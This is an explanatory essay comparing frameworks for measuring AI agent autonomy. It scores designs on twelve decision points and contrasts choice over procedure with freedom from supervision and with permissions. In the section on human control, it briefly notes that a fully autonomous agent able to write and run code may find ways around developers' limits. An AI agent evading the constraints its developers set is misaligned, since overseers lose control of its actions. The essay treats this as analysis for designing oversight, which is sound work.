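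Whether the smart home has more autonomy over procedure than the thermostat depends on who decides how its agents work together. If a designer wrote the rule that cooling starts early when a heatwave is forecast, the home may make no more choices than the thermostat, even though it has more agents. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) treats the number of agents and autonomy as separate properties, although it bases its levels of autonomy on how much a system does without human approval.

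### Structure and control

*The Future is Agentic* distinguishes structure from control. Structure includes splitting a goal into subtasks, giving agents specialized roles, using tools and keeping a memory. Control concerns who chooses the next step and when the work ends.

The paper's example is a system that recommends products for a birthday party with a Mickey Mouse theme and gluten-free food. One version always retrieves cakes, decorations and party favours in that order, then checks that they fit the theme and the diet, and ranks them. It has specialized parts and remembers the gluten restriction, but it can't reorder the steps, ask the user a new question or stop early. A version with autonomous control could ask about diets before looking for a cake, or search for decorations again after the user asks for a bigger cake.

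The paper also has a notation that helps show why adding agents doesn't give the model more control. For $n$ agents, a matrix $C$ records the open channels, with $C_{ij} = 1$ if agent $i$ may send messages to agent $j$. Three agents have 6 possible channels, and 14 agents have 182. The designers can preset every entry, or the agents can open and close channels during the run. In the fully specified bus-fare briefing, the only open channels run from the searcher to the analyst and from the analyst to the writer. Adding ten more agents in a fixed chain would make the matrix much larger, but the model still wouldn't set any of its entries.

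Because structure and control can vary independently, an experiment can change one and hold the other constant. The paper's experiment varies only structure, so any advantage it finds for multi-agent pipelines is not evidence that autonomy helps.

### Händler's three levels and four viewpoints

Händler's taxonomy grades control separately for different parts of a multi-agent system. At the static level (L0), agents follow rules that the system's architects built in. These rules may include branches, but agents can't change the rules during a run. At the adaptive level (L1), agents can adjust how the system operates within a framework that the architects set. At the self-organizing level (L2), agents work out their own way of operating, perhaps on top of a very general framework.

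He applies these levels from four viewpoints. Task management covers how the system splits a goal, distributes the tasks and combines the results. Collaboration covers how agents communicate, prompt each other and act. Composition covers which agents exist and their roles, memories and connections. Context interaction covers which data, tools and other models the system can reach and how it uses them.

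The table shows his ratings for three of the seven systems he classified in 2023. HuggingGPT has one central agent that hands work to specialist models. MetaGPT imitates a software project, with agents in roles such as architect and developer. CAMEL pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out.

| Viewpoint | Aspect | HuggingGPT | MetaGPT | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task management | Splitting the goal | L2 | L2 | L2 |
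| Task management | Distributing tasks | L1 | L0 | L0 |
| Task management | Combining results | L2 | L2 | L1 |
| Collaboration | Communication protocol | L0 | L1 | L0 |
| Collaboration | Prompts | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| Collaboration | Actions | L2 | L2 | L1 |
| Composition | Creating agents | L2 | L0 | L0 |
| Composition | Defining roles | L2 | L0 | L1 |
| Composition | Memory | L1 | L0 | L0 |
| Composition | Connections between agents | L0 | L1 | L0 |
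| Context interaction | Adding resources | L2 | L0 | L0 |
| Context interaction | Using resources | L2 | L2 | L0 |

A system can have different levels of autonomy for different decisions, because its designers can leave some to the agents and keep others. MetaGPT's agents work out how to turn a user's requirements into a design and then into code, so the system gets L2 for splitting the goal. But it gets L0 for distributing tasks, because the project always moves through the same phases in the same order.

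The ratings also suggest that having more agents doesn't make a system more autonomous. HuggingGPT, which has one central agent, reaches L2 on eight aspects, while MetaGPT reaches it on four and CAMEL on one. Händler's text rates CAMEL higher on prompts and actions than his table does, but using the text's ratings would bring CAMEL to only three.

Mixing levels of autonomy in one system can cause trouble. Händler describes a system whose agents freely split up tasks and organize their collaboration, but have a fixed set of resources. They may build a plan around a data source and then find that they can't open it. The available agents and tools determine how a low-autonomy system can handle a goal, while a high-autonomy system brings in agents and tools to suit the goal. A mixed system has to do both at once, and some of the systems Händler tested ran into dead ends or looped forever.

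The twelve aspects in his list differ from the twelve decision points in the bus-fare task. His single entry for "using resources" covers several decision points, including query wording, choice of source and choice of tool. He lists memory and roles, which the decision points leave out, but has no separate entry for when to stop. His taxonomy is better for describing how a team of agents is organized, and the decision points for describing what the team does with a task.

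### The levels for data agents

Researchers who build agents for databases and data analysis instead use a single scale with six levels. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted it from the car industry's levels of automated driving. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) teach the same scale in *Data Agents*.

| Level | Who arranges the work | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
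| L0 | Human | Human |
| L1 | Human | Human, with suggestions from the agent |
| L2 | Human | Agent, within the human's pipeline |
| L3 | Agent, with a human supervising | Agent |
| L4 | Agent, on problems it finds itself | Agent, without supervision |
| L5 | Agent, inventing new methods | Agent, without any human involvement |

The labels don't match Händler's. His L2 is the top of his scale, while L2 here is in the lower half.

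Zhu and colleagues write the two kinds of work as two functions. At L0, a human $\mathcal{H}$ does both:

$$\pi_{\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{T}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{E}) \to P, \qquad \epsilon_{\mathcal{H}}(P, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{E}) \to O.$$

The function $\pi$ takes the task $\mathcal{T}$, the data $\mathcal{D}$ and the environment $\mathcal{E}$ (databases, code interpreters and so on) and produces a pipeline $P$. The function $\epsilon$ carries out the pipeline and produces the output $O$. At L2, the agent carries out steps of the pipeline, but the human still provides $\pi$. At L3, the agent also provides $\pi$.

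In the bus-fare briefing, an L2 searcher could revise its queries as it reads, but its results would always go to the analyst and then to the writer. An L3 system might choose to use two analysts, one for ridership and one for revenue, or to add a separate agent for the letters from residents. Luo and colleagues describe current research systems as "Proto-L3" because these systems arrange their own pipelines but typically use curated tools and data.

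*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) breaks this transition into smaller steps for supply chains. Agents first carry out activities that people have defined. At higher levels, they turn objectives into tasks, break down the overall goal and interpret what it means, but people still own the goal at every level.

A ladder of autonomy levels is easy to use, but using one means assuming that systems gain choices in the same order. A system that can only revise its searches and one that can only choose its calculations would both be at L2, though they share no choices. The step from L3 to L4 removes the human supervisor, which changes oversight but not who chooses the procedure.

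### Scoring the bus-fare briefing

The twelve decision points can serve as a simple scoring sheet, on which the fully specified briefing scores 0 and the open version scores 12. Suppose the council's developers also build four designs in between.

In the low design, the searcher writes one query, the analyst chooses which figures to put into the calculator, and the writer chooses which findings to report under five set headings. Code or the prompt decides everything else. In the high design, the agents can search only the transport archive and code decides which agent acts next, but the agents make every other choice. Of the other two designs, one lets the model make all the retrieval choices and no others, and the other does the same for tools. Searches count as retrieval, so the tool rows cover only other tools, such as the calculator.

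| Decision point | Low | High | Retrieval only | Tools only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to search again | Designer | Model | Model | Designer |
| Query wording | Model | Model | Model | Designer |
| Source | Designer | Designer | Model | Designer |
| Number of documents | Designer | Model | Model | Designer |
| Which tool | Designer | Model | Designer | Model |
| Arguments | Model | Model | Designer | Model |
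| Order of calls | Designer | Model | Designer | Model |
| When to stop | Designer | Model | Designer | Model |
| How to divide the task | Designer | Model | Designer | Designer |
| Which agent acts next | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Which findings to include | Model | Model | Designer | Designer |
| How to structure the output | Designer | Model | Designer | Designer |
| **Score** | **3/12 = 0.25** | **10/12 = 0.83** | **4/12 = 0.33** | **4/12 = 0.33** |

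All four designs have the same three agents, so the number of agents explains none of the difference in their scores.

Equal scores can make different designs look alike, as the last two show. One can follow a surprising article into another archive but has to run the same calculation every time. The other can run any calculation, but only on the 20 documents that code fetched.

### What happens when some choices count for more

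Equal weights are a choice too, and not an obviously correct one. If $x_i$ is 1 when the model settles decision point $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that point, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the council cares most about finding unexpected evidence and counts each of the four retrieval points double. The weights then add up to 16. The retrieval-only design scores 8/16, or 0.50, while the tools-only design scores 4/16, or 0.25.

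| Design | Equal weights | Retrieval counts double | Retrieval counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tools only | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Retrieval only | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The high design ranks first under all three sets of weights, but the order of the others changes. The tools-only design ranks above the low design with equal weights, ties with it when retrieval counts double, and ranks below it when retrieval counts triple. A developer who picks the weights after seeing the designs can therefore often pick the winner. Anyone who publishes a weighted score should publish the completed sheet with it.

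### Ranking without weights

Some designs can be ranked by inclusion, without weighting the decision points. One design ranks above another if its model settles every decision point that the other's model settles, and at least one more.

The high design ranks above the low and tools-only designs because its agents also control query wording, tool arguments and findings. It doesn't rank above the retrieval-only design, even though it scores 0.83 and the retrieval-only design scores 0.33, because only the retrieval-only design lets the model choose the source. The low, retrieval-only and tools-only designs can't be ranked against each other either.

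Ranking by inclusion places one design above another only when the first has all of the second's choices and at least one more, so the first scores higher under any positive weights. If each design has a choice that the other lacks, the ranking leaves them unordered, because which one scores higher depends on the weights.

The retrieval-only design has one choice that the high design lacks, choosing the source, but it lacks seven that the high design has. If every other choice has a weight of 1, choosing the source would need a weight above 7 for the retrieval-only design to rank as more autonomous. Few people would value it that highly, so it is reasonable to call the high design more autonomous, as long as the exception is reported too.

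Ranking by inclusion can leave many designs unranked. There are $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ways to fill in the sheet's twelve decision points. If two sheets are filled in at random, each decision point has a 3/4 chance of allowing the first sheet to fit inside the second. The chance that all twelve allow it is $(3/4)^{12}$, or about 3%. Counting both directions, only about 6% of random pairs can be compared.

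Real designs seem easier to rank, because designers tend to hand over the same choices. The method also works with Händler's levels if one system ranks above another when it is at least as high on every aspect and higher on at least one. Six of the seven systems in his table then form a single order. CAMEL is lowest, followed by Auto-GPT and BabyAGI (which have identical levels), then SuperAGI and AgentGPT (also identical), then HuggingGPT. MetaGPT can't be ranked against any of them, because it is the only system whose agents can adapt their communication protocol but also the only one that fixes every role in advance.

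### Two published systems

Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, describe a system with 14 agents that answers questions about the results of health checkups in South Korea. A user might ask whether their blood pressure is rising, whether that is a concern and what to do about it. The system handles the question in five steps:

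1. A language model labels the question with up to four of 29 possible intents, such as looking up a result or comparing years.
2. Rules check the labels and sometimes add one. A fixed map then assigns each intent to an agent.
3. The agents work at the same time, without consulting each other. Each draws on the user's records and on a set of reference documents.
4. Code merges their answers in a set order, normally the user's own values, then general explanations, then recommendations.
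5. A model edits the merged text under detailed rules, and code removes certain errors.

The model makes at most three of the twelve choices. It divides the question into parts by choosing the intents, but only into parts that the developers foresaw. A model also picks which test results to look up, which counts as query wording, and models partly decide which findings to include. Designers make the rest of the choices, so the score is 3/12, or 0.25.

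Kim and colleagues also ran a version that picks one intent and runs one agent. The full version ran 2.33 agents per question on average, and an AI judge scored it slightly higher (1.80 out of 2, compared with 1.70). Both versions used the same map, agent prompts and editing rules, and the model's only extra freedom in the full version was choosing several intents instead of one. The full version probably did better because it addressed more parts of each question, since a single agent covered only about a third of the work the questions required. Kim and colleagues propose comparing their design with an orchestrator that has full autonomy and no list of intents.

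*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a system with only four kinds of agent, but one of them, the orchestrator, plans the work. It reads the question and writes a list of tasks, each with a search query and instructions about what to look for. Readers follow these instructions to extract the relevant information from the retrieved documents in parallel, and an aggregator combines their notes into a short report on each task. The orchestrator then either issues more tasks or calls the writer, but if the system has reached its limit on computing resources, the writer takes over regardless.

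The simplest prompts that Câmara and colleagues tested just ask for a report that answers the question. With these prompts, the models make five of the twelve choices (0.42): whether to search again, how to word the queries, how to divide the task, which findings to include and how to structure the report. The experiments have only one collection to search and no other tool to choose, and the order from reader to aggregator is fixed. The decision to call the writer also ends the research, so a scorer could credit it again under "when to stop" and get 6/12, but it is safer to count each decision once.

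The readers have little freedom because the orchestrator tells them what to extract. But a model writes those instructions during the run, so they count toward the system's autonomy, even when one agent makes most of the choices for the others.

| Group | Low briefing | Health checkup | Deep research | High briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Tools (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
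| Coordination (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Content (2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total (12)** | **3** | **3** | **5** | **10** |

The deep-research system ranks as more autonomous than the health-checkup system, however the choices are weighted, because its models make the same three choices and two more. It has far fewer kinds of agent. The low-autonomy briefing ties with the health-checkup system on points, but neither system's choices include all of the other's, because only the briefing's model chooses tool arguments and only the health-checkup system's model divides the task.

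A score like this applies to a particular set of prompts. Câmara and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the agents' prompts based on their earlier answers and feedback, and told it to add any generally useful strategy it found. A strategy the orchestrator came up with in one version may therefore become an instruction in the next. Although a model wrote that instruction, it did so before the run, so the instruction is part of the design and the orchestrator has one fewer choice to make.

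### Free agents in a fixed arrangement

Many systems combine agents that choose freely with an arrangement that stays fixed during the run. In Händler's table, all seven systems get L2 for splitting the goal, and six get L2 for using resources. None gets L2 for distributing tasks, and six get L0 for the communication protocol. He suggests that the fixed parts control the free ones.

Later systems follow the same pattern. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of 20 case studies used structured workflows in which practitioners set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, for example, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but chooses how to complete each task. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026) examines agents in the pipelines that build, test and release software. Many of these systems are described as agentic, but most are limited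 to a predefined set of actions and don't control how the pipeline is arranged.

The scoring sheet and the data-agent ladder differ most on this combination. Suppose the bus-fare agents can make all the choices about retrieval, tools and content, but the designers fix the three jobs and their order. This design scores 10/12, the same as the high design, but is only at L2 on the ladder because a human arranged the pipeline. Now suppose a model divides the task and decides which agent acts next, but each agent runs a fixed script. This design scores only 2/12, yet it is closer to L3. For it to outscore the first design, each coordination point would have to count for more than five times as much as any other point.

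Both answers are defensible. The sheet is a count of the choices the model makes, and free agents in a fixed order make many. The ladder is based mainly on one choice, how to arrange the work, which is reasonable because that choice determines which others come up. If the council's question turned out to need a legal opinion, those agents could search for one, but they couldn't add a lawyer to the team.

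The simplest remedy is to report the four group scores along with the total. The fixed-order design would score 4/4 for retrieval, 4/4 for tools, 0/2 for coordination and 2/2 for content, and readers could see from the zero that the agents can't reorganize their own work.

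## Is choosing one's own steps the same as working without supervision?

Many researchers would call a system autonomous once it no longer needs a human supervisor, regardless of who chose its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that robotics has long used the word this way, broadly to mean operating for a long time without a human operator. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, likewise uses "autonomy" only for automation without a person in the loop. The inclusion criteria in the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* put minimal human oversight under "autonomy" and the choice of tools under a separate heading, "environmental interaction".

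Freedom from supervision is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving, correcting or watching its steps. Several well-known scales mix it with a different property, autonomy over procedure.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They grade agents on five levels according to the role left to the user, and illustrate every level with the same model, tools and request. In their example, the user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT.

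| Level | User's role | How the work goes | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarizes on request | Planning, and starting or approving each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide up the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work | Taking over at any point, and a shared view of progress |
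| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which literature to explore further | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a decision on something important | Approval of consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its log | An emergency off switch |

These levels measure the agent's choices as well as its supervision. Between L1 and L3, the agent takes over the planning, so it gains choices over procedure as the user steps back. Some choices also pass from the user to the agent between L3 and L4. An L3 agent may ask the user what the final report should look like, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Both agents stop at the same point, but only the L4 agent chooses the format itself.

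The "user" in this framework can also be another AI agent. If the bus-fare analyst had to approve each of the searcher's queries, the searcher would become less autonomous, even though no person was involved. The system's score on the twelve decision points would stay the same, because a model would still decide each query's wording.

Feng and colleagues propose testing an agent by first running it without any help. If it reaches a set success rate on every task, it is L5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds. They prefer this to relying on code inspection, which misses how the user and the agent interact. But a fixed script that does its job every night would also be rated L5, although they describe an L5 agent as one that plans for itself and changes the plan as it works.

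### Direction and control

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. That direction usually comes from a principal, the person or group the system acts for. The two authors adapted their scale of autonomy from the levels of automated driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the principal does |
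|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1 | Performs a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2 | Performs a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over |
| A.3 | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees it in other circumstances |
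| A.5 | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

An unattended script is hard to place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. It performs all its tasks without oversight, which fits the wording of A.5. But they also suggest that A.1 systems may need only periodic review because their actions are predictable and tightly constrained, as a script's are. The difficulty arises because the definition combines direction and control, and a script gets all its direction before the run but may get no control during it.

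One advantage of the framework is that autonomy is only one of its four dimensions. The other three are efficacy (how much the system can affect its environment), goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle). The four ratings together form an "agentic profile".

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
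| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet get the same autonomy rating, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a Go board and Claude can operate a computer.

A Google DeepMind team published the agentic profile in *Nature* in August 2026. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, gives the example of an agent that controls a power grid. If the agent misjudges a voltage fluctuation, it may reroute power wrongly several times before its supervisor has understood the first alert. A person in the loop therefore provides real supervision only if they have enough time, information and authority to take over. 凤凰网 also points out that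 the framework is still conceptual and has no quantitative measures yet.

### Separating the two senses

Treating procedure and supervision as separate questions gives four kinds of system.

| | A person must approve each step | Nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Code or prompt fixes the steps** | The fully specified bus-fare briefing, with an official signing off each stage | A nightly script that runs the same twenty steps |
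| **The model chooses the steps** | A research agent that devises its whole plan but waits for approval before every action | The open bus-fare briefing, left to run overnight |

Unlike the nightly script, the research agent may choose every source, query and conclusion, but it stops as soon as people stop answering its requests. Defining autonomy as choosing one's own steps would make the agent highly autonomous and the script barely autonomous, while defining it as working without supervision would reverse the result.

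Requiring a person's approval takes a choice away from the model only if that person changes the outcome. If an official approves 36 of 40 proposed actions unchanged and rewrites the other 4, the model has chosen 36 of them. Rejecting an action without rewriting it takes away only part of the choice, because the official rules out one option but the model still has to come up with the next.

Feng and colleagues give an example of each mixed case. They say an agent that can only call a calculator can have low agency but high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background without supervision, while an agent with many tools can have more agency but less autonomy if it deliberately asks for feedback. Their "agency" is similar to autonomy over procedure but not identical, because it depends on which tools an agent has, and a script can have access to fifty tools without choosing any of them.

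An experiment with 450 people in the United States varied supervision while barely changing what the model did. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, gave each participant an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. GPT-4o-mini wrote the agent's messages throughout, under one of three rules:

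- **No autonomy:** the participant had to approve or edit every message.
- **Risk-contingent autonomy:** the agent sent messages by itself, but needed approval if a separate model flagged sensitive information.
- **Full autonomy:** the participant could only watch.

The labels follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The three conditions are almost the same under the procedural definition, because the model wrote every message and only the participants' edits could change its choices.

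Participants under the risk-contingent rule felt more in control than those who had to approve everything, and were better at spotting privacy leaks. A likely reason is that people pay less attention when every message needs a click. The on-screen reminder about sensitive information alone doesn't explain the difference, because it was the same in all three conditions. Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about L4, where disengaged users may approve actions without considering them. The number of required approvals can therefore be misleading even as a measure of supervision.

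Users can also change how much they supervise an agent after its developers have released it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often. Changing the settings can therefore move an agent from the left column of the table to the right while the model still chooses the same things.

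### Does more choice for the model mean less human control?

Mitchell and colleagues' scale for a model's control of program flow mainly concerns procedure. For each level, they also list what people still control.

| Type of system | What the model determines | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about program flow | Everything |
| Router | Which of two paths runs | How functions work |
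| Tool call | How functions run | What functions the system performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that people cede more control with each level of agent autonomy and that the risks grow accordingly. It concludes that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

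The claim about ceding control is true almost by definition for the control that developers exert in advance, because if the model picks the next function, the developer doesn't. It is less sound for control during a run. Both systems in the bottom row of the two-by-two table could be multi-step agents, at the same level of this scale, yet in one of them a person can block every action. The nightly script is at the lowest level, where people supposedly control everything, but nobody may be around to notice if it goes wrong.

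Their closing example also concerns supervision. In 1980, computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The case is a good argument for having people check important outputs, including those of scripted systems, but it provides little evidence about letting a model choose its own steps, because that was not the source of the danger.

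A weaker version of the argument, that a model is harder to supervise the more it chooses, is convincing. A reviewer can read a script once and know which steps it can take on any run, but has to check an agent afresh each time because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, human programming and guidance determine less of its behaviour.

At the first four levels of the scale, developers control which code the agent can access and can, for example, block communication with third parties. At the top level, the agent can write and run new code and may find ways around such limits, so giving it more choice over procedure can also weaken the controls on what it does.

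### Autonomy as authority

In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) define autonomy by what a system may do without a new human decision. Their survey covers software that helps keep online services running by detecting faults, finding their causes and repairing the damage.

| Level | Role | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Offline analytic | Score or rank the data it receives |
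| L1 | Copilot | Retrieve, explain and recommend |
| L2 | Read-only investigator | Run its own series of queries, without changing the service |
| L3 | Supervised operator | Carry out a specific action after a person approves it |
| L4 | Bounded closed loop | Investigate, and carry out reversible actions from a pre-approved set |

They assign each system the level it reached in its evaluation, not the one its design might allow. Of the 22 systems they audited, 14 were copilots and 6 were read-only investigators. Only 2 had authority to make changes, both within tight restrictions.

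Suppose a payment service slows down because a new release uses too much memory. An L2 agent can decide to inspect the slow requests, compare them with recent changes and identify the release, but it can't roll the release back. A simple controller may be able to restart the service whenever it slows down, but it can't find out why. The controller has more authority than the L2 agent even though it makes far fewer choices.

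The survey's notation shows the difference. The agent's next decision $d_t$ comes from a policy $\pi$, which takes in the evidence so far, the available tools and other information. If the decision is an action $a_t$, it must satisfy

$$a_t \in A_t^{\text{allowed}},$$

where $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$ is the set of actions that need no new human decision. Autonomy over procedure depends on how far the model supplies the policy, while authority depends on what the set contains. Zhao and colleagues have separate words for the two. They define "agentic" partly by whether a system selects its own observations and tools, and keep "autonomy" for authority.

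### Which feedback loop can the agent close?

In chemistry, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, define autonomy by the outermost feedback loop that an agent can reliably close without mandatory human intervention. They distinguish three loops:

- **Computational:** the agent uses digital evidence, such as a simulation, to change a scientific decision, such as which molecule to try next.
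- **Physical:** the agent also designs or adapts an experiment, runs it and uses the feedback.
- **Scientific agenda:** the agent also uses accumulated evidence to choose and pursue new research questions.

For each loop $d$, let $C_d = 1$ if the agent completes the loop and the number of mandatory human decisions inside it, $H_d$, is zero. Otherwise $C_d = 0$. The level is then

$$L = 1 + C_{\text{comp}} + C_{\text{phys}} + C_{\text{sci}}.$$

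An agent can close a larger loop only if it also closes the smaller ones, so the levels are ordered from L1 to L4. Monitoring and emergency stops don't lower an agent's level, as long as it can otherwise continue. None of the systems in the survey reached L4.

This definition requires both choice and freedom from supervision. A robot that replays a fixed protocol is L1 even if nobody is in the laboratory, because it doesn't change its decisions in response to evidence. AutoLabs, a system that writes and corrects laboratory protocols, is L2 rather than L3 because a person has to verify each protocol before the equipment runs it.

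An agent that needed approval for every action would also be L1, since no loop would be free of mandatory human decisions. The two mixed cells of the two-by-two table therefore end up at the same level for opposite reasons. Someone who knows only that a system is L1 can't tell whether it lacks choices or has too many approvals to wait for. Li and colleagues also propose a separate measure that would help:

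$$R_H = \frac{\text{mandatory human decisions}}{\text{consequential decisions in the workflow}}.$$

It would be 1 for the agent that always needs approval and 0 for the unattended robot.

### Harm depends on what a system can reach

The most serious objection to the procedural definition is that none of the twelve decision points records what a system has permission to change. Suppose two versions of the open bus-fare briefing both score 12 out of 12, but one can only read archives and write a document, while the other can also set prices in the ticketing system. The second could do far more harm despite having the same score. Even a script that scores 0 could charge every passenger the wrong fare if it had access to those prices.

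Researchers who write about risk tend to focus on what an agent is allowed to do and what it can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Their efficacy rating combines how much control an agent has with how consequential its environment is, so limited control of the physical world and full control of a simulation are both rated E.3. Li and colleagues say a chemistry agent's risk depends on its authority, whether its actions are reversible, which substances and equipment it can affect, and what happens if it makes a mistake.

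The amount of supervision an agent gets doesn't fully determine how risky it is. Feng and colleagues consider a hypothetical L5 agent that can earn money on its own about as risky as an L4 agent that needs only a user's simple approval to do so.

The best reply is that the procedural definition instead explains how much a system's behaviour can vary. Over five tool calls, a script with a fixed order has one possible sequence of tools, while a model that can pick any of ten tools each time has $10^5$, or 100,000. In practice, a model will use only a small fraction of them, since models often repeat sequences from run to run. But a developer who has tested a few runs of the model still knows much less about its next run than a developer who wrote the sequence in the script knows about the script's.

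Autonomy over procedure also affects how much a permission matters. A script with access to the ticketing system uses it only in the ways its designer wrote down, while an agent with the same access could use it in any way the permission allows, including ways nobody considered. It therefore makes sense to report both permissions and autonomy over procedure, along with the supervision.

| System | Choices the model makes | Approval needed | What it can change |
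|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly fare update, scripted | None | None | Live ticket prices |
| Open briefing, supervised | All twelve | Every action | A draft document |
| Open briefing, unattended | All twelve | None | A draft document |
| Open briefing with ticketing access | All twelve | Price changes | A draft document and live ticket prices |

The fare script and the agent can both change what passengers pay, but they need different safeguards. The council can test the script in advance and have code reject any price outside a set range. The same price limit would help with the agent, but its developers can't list in advance the reasons it might propose a change, so the official who approves the change also has to check the reasons for it.

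## Can autonomy be read from the code, or only from runs?

A scorer can identify a system's permitted autonomy by reading its design, but has to run the system to find its exercised autonomy. Permitted autonomy consists of the decisions that the code and prompts leave to the model, and exercised autonomy consists of those that the model makes differently depending on the task or the evidence. For example, a harness may allow forty searches while the model makes exactly one on every task.

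### Unused search budgets

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the number of tool calls an agent may make from the number it makes. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro tools for searching the web and opening pages, and varied the cap on calls to each. The questions came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

| Cap per tool | Average searches made | Correct answers |
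|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 10.3% |
| 30 | 13.77 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 14.24 | 12.6% |

The lowest cap probably held the model back on some questions, but raising the cap from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question. Liu and colleagues found that the model, which had no information about its remaining budget, often stopped because it treated its answer as good enough or had run out of ideas. They then had the harness display the remaining budget after every call, along with some advice on using it. With a cap of 10, the average rose to 8.48 searches and accuracy to 12.8%. The model had the same options as before, so a small addition to its context changed how much of its freedom it used.

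*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a similar plateau. On 258 questions, the agent ran out of calls 118 times when the cap was 10, and 11 times when it was 30. With caps above 30, it used about 13 turns on average, regardless of the cap.

### Code inspection

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring agents by inspection, without running them. This is inexpensive and avoids any damage a running agent could do. The paper defines autonomy as a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. It scores five attributes at three levels each. Two attributes cover impact (what the system can do), and three cover oversight (how people direct and monitor it).

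In a trial of the method, three researchers each rated ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, and then agreed on a rating for each application.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Applications rated lower, middle, higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Runs arbitrary code | 0, 2, 8 | 0.30 |
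| Impact: environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Open access to the internet and the host machine | 1, 2, 7 | 0.60 |
| Oversight: orchestration | Predetermined interaction between agents | Unbounded interaction | 2, 5, 3 | 0.67 |
| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2, 1, 7 | 0.65 |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5, 5, 0 | 0.47 |

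The orchestration attribute is closest to autonomy over procedure, since it concerns which agent acts next and when the work ends. The actions attribute is partly relevant, because a model that can write code has more tools and arguments to choose from, but it records which actions are available, not who picks them. The environment attribute measures how far the agent's actions can reach, and the other two measure supervision. None of the five covers retrieval or the content of the output.

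Even the orchestration score is only a rough guide to who chooses, because the raters looked for a cap on rounds or automatic replies. A cap of one or less counts as lower autonomy, a larger cap as middle, and no cap as higher. Five agents that take turns in a fixed order with no cap would therefore get the highest rating, while a model that picks every speaker within a limit of ten rounds would get the middle one.

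Two of the applications got ratings that varied widely by attribute. Composio got the lowest rating for orchestration but the highest for actions, environment and human in the loop. GPT-Academic got the highest for orchestration but the lowest for human in the loop, because it always consults the user.

The kappa column measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

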